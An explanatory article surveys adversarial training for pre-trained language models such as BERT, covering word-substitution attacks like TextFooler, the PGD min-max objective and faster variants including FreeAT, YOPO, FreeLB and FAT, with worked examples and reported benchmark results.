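# Adversarial training for pre-trained language models: methods, measured robustness and remaining gaps

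## What is adversarial training, and why is text a hard case for it?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to each input that push the model towards a wrong answer, and the model learns to give the right answer on the altered input. Researchers developed the method on images in the mid-2010s and soon applied it to language. They have used it there both to protect models from people who tamper with the input and to raise accuracy on unaltered text, two purposes that are easily confused.

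### Language models and how they take in text

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has been trained on a large amount of ordinary text and can then be adapted to a particular task. Much of the research on adversarial training for text starts from BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. They pre-trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles by selecting 15% of the tokens in each passage, hiding most of these, and having the network predict the original tokens. This step needs no labelled data. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a smaller labelled set, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, with a new output layer that turns its final vector into a score for each label. Fine-tuning updates all the parameters, of which the smaller BERT has 110 million, but Devlin and colleagues report that it takes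 an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised chip.

A neural network computes with numbers, so software first has to convert the text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries for BERT), and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. Every calculation after the lookup is smooth, so a slight change to an embedding changes the output slightly. The lookup itself is not smooth, because a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with a different token. Today's generative models are far larger, but they convert text in the same way.

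### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err without changing the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a mild example. A BERT classifier fine-tuned on film reviews correctly labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changing "film" to "films" switches the prediction to positive.

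Programs can find such changes automatically. A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the model errs. The best-known is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It starts with the words that most affect the prediction and requires only the model's output scores, not its parameters. On a set of short film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six.

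*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines three measures that recur in this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to change its predictions. Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts for which the attacker succeeds. For an undefended BERT sorting news stories by topic, with TextFooler as the attacker, the paper reports clean accuracy of 94.5%, accuracy under attack of 19.1% and an attack success rate of 79.6%. An attacker has no reason to alter texts the model already gets wrong, so the success rate should be close to the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, which is 75.4 / 94.5, or just under 80%.

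The last two figures depend on the attacker as much as on the model. Li and colleagues let the attacker change at most 30% of the words in a news story, choose from at most 50 candidates per word, and query the model a limited number of times. Loosening any of these limits makes the same model look weaker, so accuracies under attack are not comparable between papers that set different limits. Some recent work on large models uses a simpler measure. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) takes ready-made altered versions of standard test questions, some of them generated by TextFooler, and reports how far accuracy drops between the original and the altered set. This is convenient, but a ready-made set does not adapt to the model under test, so a small drop on it is weaker evidence of robustness than high accuracy against an attack that does.

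### The min-max objective

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the first systematic account of why small changes to an input do so much damage. Szegedy and others had already found adversarial images and trained on them, but finding each one took a slow optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, nearly the reverse of the common guess that they were too irregular. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, and an image has thousands of inputs.

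If that is right, one gradient is enough to build an attack. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss (the number that training tries to make small) responds to each input value, then moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. They then trained on an even mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on attacked inputs, to "continually update our supply of adversarial examples" as the model changed. On handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size gave little or no protection, leaving the error rate at 86% to 90%.

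Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the form it has kept. With a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ as the set of permitted changes, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution that such pairs come from; in practice, it is the average over the training set. The perturbation $\delta$ has size $\|\delta\|$, which can be at most the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximization finds the permitted perturbation of each input that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization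 chooses the parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. If the worst-case loss on an input is close to zero, no permitted perturbation of that input can fool the model, but a larger one still might.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the version that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write down for embeddings, one step is

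$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_{\delta}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta_t,\, y).$$

The subscript $t$ counts the steps. The gradient $g_t$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Dividing it by its own length keeps only the direction, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move. The projection $\Pi$ returns any perturbation that has left the ball to its surface and leaves those inside unchanged. (The procedure is called "descent" even though it raises the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.) After a few such steps, an ordinary training update lowers the loss at $x+\delta$, and training moves on to the next batch.

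Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD approximates the worst perturbation by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concede that a much worse perturbation could still exist in some isolated spot, but say gradient methods would have trouble finding it. When the perturbation radius was large, networks trained only on the weaker, one-step fast gradient sign attack learned to handle that narrow family of examples and had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD itself gave 89.3% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the equivalent figure was 45.8%, compared with 87.3% for the same network on unperturbed images. These results are from 2017 and cover only small images, and the CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack was low even then.

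Suppose a sentiment classifier reads one token, whose embedding is (1.0, 0.5), and multiplies it by the weights (2, −1) to get a score of 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Any score above zero means "positive", which is the right label here. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights, (−2, 1). The weights have length √5, about 2.24, so the worst shift of size 0.5 is roughly (−0.45, 0.22). It moves the embedding to (0.55, 0.72) and lowers the score to 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.24, or about 0.38, so the prediction is still right. The prediction flips when the shift is larger than 1.5 / 2.24, or about 0.67. For example, a shift of size 0.7 lowers the score to about −0.07.

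PGD with steps of 0.2 would travel 0.6 in three steps, and the projection would pull it back to 0.5, giving the same answer. A single long step works just as well in a linear model because the gradient's direction is constant. In a deep network the direction changes along the way, so several short steps find more damaging shifts than one long step. Direction also matters more than distance. A shift of size 0.5 along (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the weights, leaves the score at 1.5, and in a space of hundreds of dimensions nearly every random direction is close to perpendicular to the weights. This is why noise was such a poor substitute in the digit experiment.

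With the usual logistic loss, the loss on the token is 0.20 before the shift of size 0.5 and 0.52 after it. Ordinary training minimizes the first loss, and adversarial training minimizes the second. Doubling the weights would not change the size of shift needed to flip the prediction, because the score and the amount the shift removes from it would both double. Doubling the embedding would increase the shift needed, because the score would rise to 3.0 while a shift of 0.5 would still remove only 1.12. But this improves the loss only by making the radius small relative to the embedding, and people who apply adversarial training to text have had to watch for it.

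### Why text is harder than images

A photograph is still a photograph after every pixel shifts by a small amount, but the point (0.55, 0.72) in the example is not a word unless the vocabulary happens to contain a token with exactly that embedding. BERT's 30,000 tokens are scattered through a 768-dimensional space, and a gradient step almost always ends between them. Rounding to the nearest token helps little after a small step, because the nearest token is usually the one the step started from.

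The alternative is to search over real words, but there are far too many combinations to try them all. News stories in the benchmark of Li and colleagues average 44 words. If an attacker may change 13 of them and has 50 candidates for each, there are about $10^{22}$ possible versions for any one choice of the 13 positions. Practical attacks therefore search greedily, word by word, and test a few thousand versions at most.

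The other obstacle is that altering a text can change its meaning. A change to an image can be too faint for the eye to notice, which guarantees that the correct label stays the same. But as Morris and colleagues point out, readers can always tell two different texts apart. Someone has to judge whether the altered text still means the same, and automatic methods do this poorly. In one review they examined, TextFooler had replaced "riveting" with "baffling", so a classifier that switched its label to "negative" arguably made no mistake.

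*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) measured how common such failures are. It examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Only 20.2% matched the sense the word had in its sentence, while another 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", for example, WordNet offers "commend", which fits, but also "urge", which belongs to the sense of recommending a course of action. Attacks that take candidates from word embeddings or from BERT's own predictions did no better: among 30 candidates for a word, fewer than one on average was a synonym in the right sense.

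Human evaluations of altered text conflict less than the published numbers suggest, because the raters answered different questions. Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered film reviews, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. Morris and colleagues used a stricter test, asking whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's output averaged 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree". "I highly urge it" is bad English and says something slightly different from the original, yet most readers would still call it positive. Many clumsy substitutions are therefore fair tests of a sentiment classifier. In other tasks, a similarly small change can make the original label wrong. For example, a caption that mentions a running kid implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running".

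The measured threat depends heavily on the quality of the substitutions. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The stricter filter also removed some valid attacks, which explains part of the fall, so the true rate for valid examples probably lies between the two figures. Low accuracy under attack therefore reflects both real model errors and texts that no careful reader would accept. Bad substitutions also harm training. If "baffling" replaces "riveting" in a film review and the label stays positive, the model learns something false. Morris and colleagues saw accuracy drop after training on TextFooler's examples, but not after training on those from the stricter version.

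### Shifting embeddings instead of words

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided both obstacles by perturbing word embeddings instead of words. They joined the embeddings of the whole text into one long vector $s$ and added the perturbation to it. Embeddings are continuous, so any gradient step gives a valid input, and because no word changes, there is no risk of choosing a bad synonym. The assumption is that a small enough shift leaves the label unchanged. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, so that the model could not weaken the perturbation's effect by learning larger embeddings.

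Their label-based form takes a single step:

$$r = -\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad g = \nabla_{s}\log p(y\mid s;\hat\theta).$$

Here $p(y\mid s;\hat\theta)$ is the probability that the current model, with its parameters held fixed at $\hat\theta$, gives the correct label $y$, and $r$ corresponds to $\delta$. The minus sign moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers this probability. This is the same step as in the two-number example, applied to a whole text at once. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss at $s+r$.

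The label-free form is virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had introduced outside the text domain. It asks only that the model's prediction stay the same when the embeddings move. The penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\,p(\cdot\mid s;\hat\theta)\;\|\;p(\cdot\mid s+r;\theta)\,\right],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. No $y$ appears in it, so unlabelled text will do. Finding the worst $r$ takes a small trick. At $r=0$ the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient vanishes, which gives no direction to follow. The algorithm therefore starts from a tiny random vector, takes the gradient there, and stretches the result to length $\varepsilon$. A later paper, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues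 (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, explains the name: without labels, the directions are only "virtually" adversarial. Usage has since loosened. Zhu and colleagues, for example, call their shifted embeddings "virtual" adversarial examples although their method uses labels throughout.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow tested both forms on an LSTM, a recurrent network that predates BERT, which they had also pre-trained on text. The baseline misclassified 7.39% of the test reviews in the IMDB film review dataset. The label-based form reduced this to 6.21%, and the virtual form, which could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, reduced it to 5.91%. Random shifts of the embeddings gave error rates of 7.20% with labelled text alone and 6.78% with the unlabelled text added, so most of the gain came from choosing the direction well. Label-based training also changed the embeddings. "Bad" was the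 third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the baseline model, presumably because the two words fit the same slots in a sentence, but the nineteenth after label-based training.

The virtual form has an inherent weakness because it rewards stable predictions whether or not they are right. In a Rotten Tomatoes test with about 9,600 labelled snippets and nearly eight million unlabelled product reviews, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while the label-based form lowered it to 16.8%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the unlabelled text had outweighed the labels.

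None of these figures involves an attacker, by design. A shifted embedding matches no word, and an outsider who types text into a system cannot reach the embeddings, so the method was, in the paper's words, "no longer intended as a defense". Zhu and colleagues were later more hopeful, arguing that an adversary who can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who can only swap words. This is true if the embeddings can move any distance. If they can only move within a set radius, it depends on whether that radius is large enough to reach "films" from "film", and a small radius may not reach any other token.

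### Searching in the training loop, or adding attacks once

A simpler way to train on attacks is to run an attack program on the training set, add the texts that fooled the model to that set with their original labels, and train again. Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler and retrained BERT on the enlarged set of film reviews. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%.

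The gain is small because the fixed set of attacks was found against the model before retraining. In the min-max formula, the maximum is inside the minimum, so every change to $\theta$ requires a new search for $\delta$. The retrained model has different weak points, which an attacker finds by searching again. One or two altered copies per text also leave nearly all of those $10^{22}$ versions unseen. Papers differ on whether to call this method adversarial training. Li and colleagues keep "adversarial data augmentation" separate from adversarial training proper, whereas Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, count both as adversarial training.

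Searching for attacks during training is not automatically better, though, because the result also depends on what is searched over. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), PGD on embeddings typically protected less against word swaps than training on real token changes did. The search also takes more computation. Augmentation generates its attacks once, while PGD with $K$ steps needs $K$ extra forward and backward passes for every batch, on top of the one that updates the parameters, so with seven steps an hour of fine-tuning becomes about eight. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to make better use of those passes.

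## How does reusing gradients make adversarial training cheaper?

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into searching for perturbations. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training a wide image network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes normally and 5,418 minutes with seven PGD steps per batch. That is about seven times as long, slightly less than the eightfold increase predicted by counting forward and backward passes. Language models have the same slowdown. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) reports that PGD training of the smaller BERT on 25,000 IMDB reviews took about two hours per epoch (one pass through the training set) on a single graphics card.

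### Two gradients from one backward pass

A search step and a training step do nearly the same computation. Both run the input forward through the network to get the loss, then go backwards layer by layer, computing how the loss depends on each layer's output. The search needs the gradient for the embeddings, which are at the bottom of the network, so its backward pass crosses every layer and produces almost everything needed for the weight gradients. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that the two gradients share the same components of the chain rule. PGD discards the weight gradients at each of its $K$ search steps, then runs one more pass to compute them at the final perturbation.

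The one-token sentiment classifier from the previous section shows the overlap between the two gradient calculations. Its weights are (2, −1), the embedding is (1.0, 0.5) and the score is 1.5. With the logistic loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −0.18. Multiplying this derivative by the weights gives the embedding gradient, (−0.36, 0.18), and multiplying it by the embedding gives the weight gradient, (−0.18, −0.09). In a deep network, the shared factor takes a long calculation, so computing it once for both gradients avoids repeating that work.

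Zhu and colleagues say that the parameter gradients come "with almost no overhead". This holds for ordinary training code, which computes both parameter and input gradients on every backward pass anyway, but the parameter gradients do require extra arithmetic. A large weight matrix takes one multiplication on the forward pass and two of the same size on the backward pass, one to pass the gradient to the layer below and one to compute the gradient for the weights. A search for perturbations that skipped the weight gradients would do about two thirds of the work of a full forward and backward pass.

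### FreeAT: updating the model at every step

FreeAT, a method by Shafahi and colleagues, uses the gradients for both the parameters and the perturbation from the same backward pass. It trains on each batch $m$ times in a row. Each time, it runs one forward and backward pass at the current perturbation, takes a descent step on the parameters and an ascent step on the perturbation, and clips the perturbation to the permitted range. It also divides the number of epochs by $m$, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training.

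FreeAT starts each new batch of images with the final perturbation from the previous batch, although the images are different. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training for images, connects this choice to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. For text, it is harder to see why a perturbation found for the fifth token of one sentence should suit the fifth token of another.

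On CIFAR-10, training with $m=8$ took 785 minutes, and the network classified 46.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, one point more than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 86.0%, about one point lower than theirs. Using too few repeats gave a weak defence, with 33.9% accuracy under attack at $m=2$. Too many repeats reduced accuracy on unaltered images, because training for so long on one batch may make the network forget the others.

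FreeAT is "free" only compared with a long ordinary training schedule, which has enough epochs to divide by eight. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that FreeAT still took more than ten hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, when ordinary training can finish in minutes. Fine-tuning a language model usually takes a few epochs, which leaves much less room to reduce them.

Zhu and colleagues raise a different objection, which they call the stale gradient problem. At each step, FreeAT computes the gradients for the parameters and the perturbation using the old values of both, then updates both. The new perturbation is therefore an attack on the model before its update, and the new parameters are fitted to the old perturbation. The mismatch grows with the size of the steps.

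### YOPO: extra steps in the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed YOPO, the method in *You Only Propagate Once*, to get more search steps out of each full pass. A perturbation of the input affects the loss only through the first layer. YOPO runs a full pass to find the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, then holds that gradient fixed. For each further step on the perturbation, it only multiplies the fixed gradient by the derivative of the first layer, which takes a fraction of the computation of a full pass.

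YOPO-$m$-$n$ runs $m$ full passes with $n$ perturbation steps after each, so YOPO-5-3 takes fifteen steps with little more computation than five full passes. It sums the parameter gradients from the $m$ perturbations and updates the model once per batch, which avoids FreeAT's stale gradients. Zhang and colleagues derived the scheme from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control, by treating training as a game between the network and an adversary. On CIFAR-10, with a wide network, YOPO-5-3 took 476 minutes and reached 48.0% accuracy under attack, while ten-step PGD took 2,713 minutes and reached 47.0%. Ordinary training took 233 minutes. Shafahi and colleagues later matched the network and batch size and also got 48.0% with FreeAT.

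Zhu and colleagues accept YOPO's speed but question the explanation for it. In the original code, the first layer is a convolution, which is linear, so its derivative is the same everywhere. Because the upper gradient is also fixed, all $n$ steps add the same vector and amount to one step $n$ times as long. The theory also assumes a twice continuously differentiable loss, but the networks in the experiments use ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the reasons for YOPO's success remain obscure. Their criticism doesn't affect the timings, but it suggests that a plain PGD step of the right length might have worked as well.

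### FreeLB, line by line

FreeLB keeps YOPO's single update per batch and drops the first-layer steps. For each batch it proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a random perturbation $\delta_0$, each of whose $N$ entries is uniform between $-\varepsilon/\sqrt{N}$ and $\varepsilon/\sqrt{N}$, and set a running total $G_0$ to zero.
2. Run one forward and backward pass at $x+\delta_{t-1}$, where $x$ holds the embeddings of the text, and keep the gradients for both the parameters and the perturbation.
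3. Add a share of the parameter gradient, averaged over the batch $B$, to the running total:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in B}\left[\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{t-1},\, y)\right].$$

4. Take one PGD step of length $\alpha$ with the perturbation gradient, projection included, to get $\delta_t$.
5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau G_K$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate. Then take the next batch and draw a new random perturbation.

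The parameters stay fixed throughout the search, so every gradient in the total is computed on the same model. Because of the order of steps 3 and 4, the first gradient in the total comes from the random start, and the last perturbation, $\delta_K$, never contributes to the update. With $K=3$, the model learns from one randomly shifted copy of each text and two adversarial copies, while with $K=1$, FreeLB would train only on the randomly shifted copy.

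FreeLB therefore trains on milder perturbations than PGD does. In the one-token example, with steps of 0.2 and a start at zero for simplicity, FreeLB averages losses of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.44, which gives a mean of 0.31. PGD trains only on the end point, where the loss is 0.52. Zhu and colleagues chose even milder settings for real tasks. For SST-2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive, they used a radius of 0.6, steps of 0.1 and $K=2$. A random start drawn as above has a length of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$, here 0.35, and the only adversarial point in the update is one step of 0.1 away from it.

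The objective that these steps approximately minimise is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta\in I_t} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right], \qquad I_t=\{\delta:\ \|\delta-\delta_0\|\le \alpha t,\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The set $I_t$ contains the perturbations that can be reached from the random start in $t$ steps without leaving the ball. At $t=0$ it contains only $\delta_0$, and it grows with every step. PGD's min-max objective takes a single maximum over the whole ball, whereas FreeLB's objective averages $K$ maxima over these growing sets.

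Averaging gradients over $K$ shifted copies is the same arithmetic as averaging over a batch $K$ times as large, so 32 sentences with $K=3$ count as 96 examples. This is why the method's name is short for "Free Large-Batch". Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) call the equivalence approximate in the notes to their released code for *Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*. The copies share their sentences and labels, so they add no new text. Each copy also depends on the gradient at the one before it, so a computer has to process them in sequence, while it could process a real batch of 96 in parallel.

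### Keeping one dropout mask

Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass to prevent overfitting. If each of FreeLB's $K$ passes drew its own selection, or mask, each search step would follow the gradient of one network, and the next pass would apply the updated perturbation to a slightly different one. This would bring back the stale gradient problem in another form. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw one mask per batch and keep it for all $K$ passes.

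A similar mismatch can be worse in image models. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes training that broke down when it reused gradients from a search in which batch normalisation, a rescaling step, ran in a different mode from the one used for training. BERT and its relatives avoid this particular failure because they normalise each token's vector separately, but their search gradients are still sound for training only if the search and the training step use the same network.

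### Counting the passes

For $K=3$, the cost per batch is as follows.

| Method | Full passes | Perturbed copies used in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 |
| PGD | 4 | 1 |
| FreeLB | 3 | 3 |

A run of 1,000 batches thus takes 1,000 passes with ordinary training, 4,000 with PGD and 3,000 with FreeLB. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), which uses FreeLB as a baseline, describes it as avoiding a separate gradient calculation for each step. This is incorrect, because every step still needs its own pass. FreeLB saves only the extra pass that PGD runs at the end, so the relative saving shrinks as $K$ grows.

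Even that saving depends on how PGD is implemented. Ordinary training takes three multiplications per weight matrix, and FreeLB with $K=3$ takes nine. PGD also takes nine if it skips the weight gradients during the search, with two for each of the three search steps and three for the update. FreeLB therefore takes less computation than PGD that computes those gradients, and about as much as PGD that skips them. Zhu and colleagues claim only that FreeLB gets its additional training examples with no more computation than PGD. At the settings they used, it takes two to three times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

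### Results on GLUE

Zhu and colleagues evaluated FreeLB mainly on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, and measured accuracy on unaltered text. On the test sets, whose labels are hidden on the benchmark's server, FreeLB raised the overall score of the smaller BERT from 78.3 to 79.4. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 84.8% to 83.5% on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. For RoBERTa-large, a bigger model trained with an improved version of BERT's recipe, the overall score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with the higher score coming from an ensemble of seven models per task. Neither comparison includes a measure of spread, so the test scores alone can't show whether the 0.3-point gain would recur if the experiment were repeated.

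The development-set results are a better check because Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times per task with different random seeds. The table gives medians, with standard deviations in brackets. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100. Scores on the other two tasks are accuracies in per cent. All the adversarial methods here use $K=3$, and YOPO takes two steps that take little compute after each full pass.

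| Task | Ordinary | YOPO | FreeLB, new mask at each step | FreeLB, one mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 85.61 (1.67) | 87.05 (1.36) | 87.14 (1.29) | 88.13 (1.21) |
| CoLA | 67.57 (1.30) | 70.40 (0.91) | 69.31 (1.16) | 71.12 (0.90) |
| MRPC | 90.69 (0.54) | 90.44 (0.62) | 90.93 (0.66) | 91.42 (0.72) |

FreeLB's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is clearly larger than the spread between seeds on RTE and CoLA, but about as large as the spread on MRPC. Keeping one dropout mask accounts for two fifths to two thirds of the gain, though on RTE the difference between the two masking schemes is smaller than one standard deviation. For this test, Zhu and colleagues treated everything up to the end of the first Transformer block as YOPO's first layer, so that its low-compute steps would not amount to one long step. They ran YOPO with FreeLB's settings, adjusting only the step size, and left a full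 search for YOPO's best settings to future work.

FreeLB also had a higher median score than PGD and FreeAT on the eight GLUE tasks compared, sometimes by very little. On QQP, a test of whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, FreeLB scored 92.60% with a spread of 0.03, PGD 92.49% with 0.07 and FreeAT 92.48% with 0.08. One of the five PGD runs failed to converge on STS-B, a sentence-similarity test, as did one of the five FreeAT runs on RTE. All three methods used the same step size and number of steps, so the comparison does not show how PGD or FreeAT would perform with settings chosen for them. The gains outside GLUE were also small. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a single FreeLB model scored 72.2% on the test set, compared with 72.1% for the published RoBERTa result.

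Training on milder points did not make FreeLB models more fragile to small shifts in their embeddings. Zhu and colleagues took development examples that every model classified correctly and used a 2,000-step PGD search to find how much the loss could rise near each one. On RTE, the median rise was 0.00051 after ordinary training, 0.00047 after PGD training and 0.00030 after FreeLB. On CoLA, the PGD model did far worse than the ordinary one, at 0.0128 against 0.0006, while FreeLB reached 0.00014. However, FreeLB's standard deviations were roughly 50 to 1,000 times its medians, so some examples remained very easy to disturb. The test also shifted embedding vectors rather than changing words. Li and colleagues later adapted FreeLB to word-substitution attacks under the name FreeLB++.

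### Reusing perturbations from one epoch to the next

FreeLB discards its perturbations after every batch, although the same text will return in the next epoch. Earlier work on images reuses perturbations across epochs. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) starts each search from the adversarial image produced in the previous epoch, and *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) does much the same with one large step per epoch. The search then continues throughout training instead of restarting each time.

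Yang and colleagues brought the idea to BERT after two measurements on 1,000 IMDB reviews. They compared the signs of perturbations entry by entry. One-step and multi-step searches agreed on more than 90% of the entries, and the perturbations of the same review in successive epochs agreed on 77% to 97%. (Two unrelated directions would agree on about half.) Their method, FAT, therefore takes only one search step and starts it from

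$$\delta_0 = \frac{u \odot \operatorname{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}},$$

where $\delta'$ is the perturbation of the same text in the previous epoch, $n$ is the number of words, $d$ is the length of an embedding, and the entries of $u$ are random numbers between 0 and a small limit. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The start thus keeps the old signs and draws new magnitudes. One step of length $\varepsilon$ along the normalised gradient follows, without projection, and then an ordinary update.

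FAT takes two passes per batch, one for the search and one for the update. Five-step PGD takes six, so thirty epochs of FAT require as many passes as ten of PGD. FAT saves computation by shortening the search and does not recycle parameter gradients. The stored signs are meant to make up for the missing steps.

Yang and colleagues also ran FAT with random starts to isolate the effect of the stored signs. On IMDB, the stored signs raised accuracy under attack by TextFooler from 67.3% to 70.8%. Across three datasets and three attack programs, they raised accuracy in seven of nine comparisons, with changes from −2.3 to +5.3 points. Each accuracy was measured on 800 test texts, so its sampling error is nearly two points. The smaller differences could therefore be due to chance, but the overall pattern favours reuse.

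Reuse explains only a small part of FAT's reported lead over PGD, which scored 26.3% on IMDB. With random starts instead of reuse, FAT was already 41 points ahead. Yang and colleagues attribute the lead to FAT's larger number of epochs and to the fact that one-step and multi-step searches nearly agree. They took the PGD figures from an earlier paper instead of running PGD themselves, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

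A variant called FAT-$I$ searches for a new perturbation once every $I$ epochs and reuses the stored one in between. With $I=3$, training takes two thirds of FAT's time. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 70.8% to 64.0% on IMDB but only from 62.3% to 60.1% on AG News, whose news stories are shorter. IMDB reviews average 268 words, so storing one perturbation for every training review takes about five billion numbers. FAT can store each number as a single bit because it needs only the sign, but FAT-$I$ needs the full values.

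One-step training carries a known risk in image models. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network keeps getting better at resisting one-step attacks while its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to nearly zero. Such a collapse seems unlikely in Yang and colleagues' models, because FAT held up well against the attacks they ran. However, those attacks all produced altered text, and none was a multi-step search over embeddings, which is the standard test for catastrophic overfitting. Robustness on IMDB did decline slightly after thirty epochs, and Yang and colleagues suspected that the perturbations had become too similar from one epoch to the next.

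### Reuse in recent work

Reusing gradients saves computation in *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a newer method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) combines this method with a one-step perturbation built from the gradient of the ordinary loss. When most weights are frozen, there are very few weight gradients to compute, so computing them adds almost no computation to each search pass. Three-step PGD then takes eight multiplications per frozen matrix and FreeLB takes six, which restores the saving that careful programming erased in full fine-tuning.

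Other recent papers run a new search each time. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trained the small generative model GPT-2 on a billion tokens, taking ten PGD steps from a random start before each of 1,908 updates. Reuse across epochs would not have helped there if each passage appeared only once in the training data. *SecPO* (2026), a study of defences against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, resets its embedding perturbations for every training example and optimises them for five or ten steps. It searches over embeddings because searching over real tokens would take far more computation.

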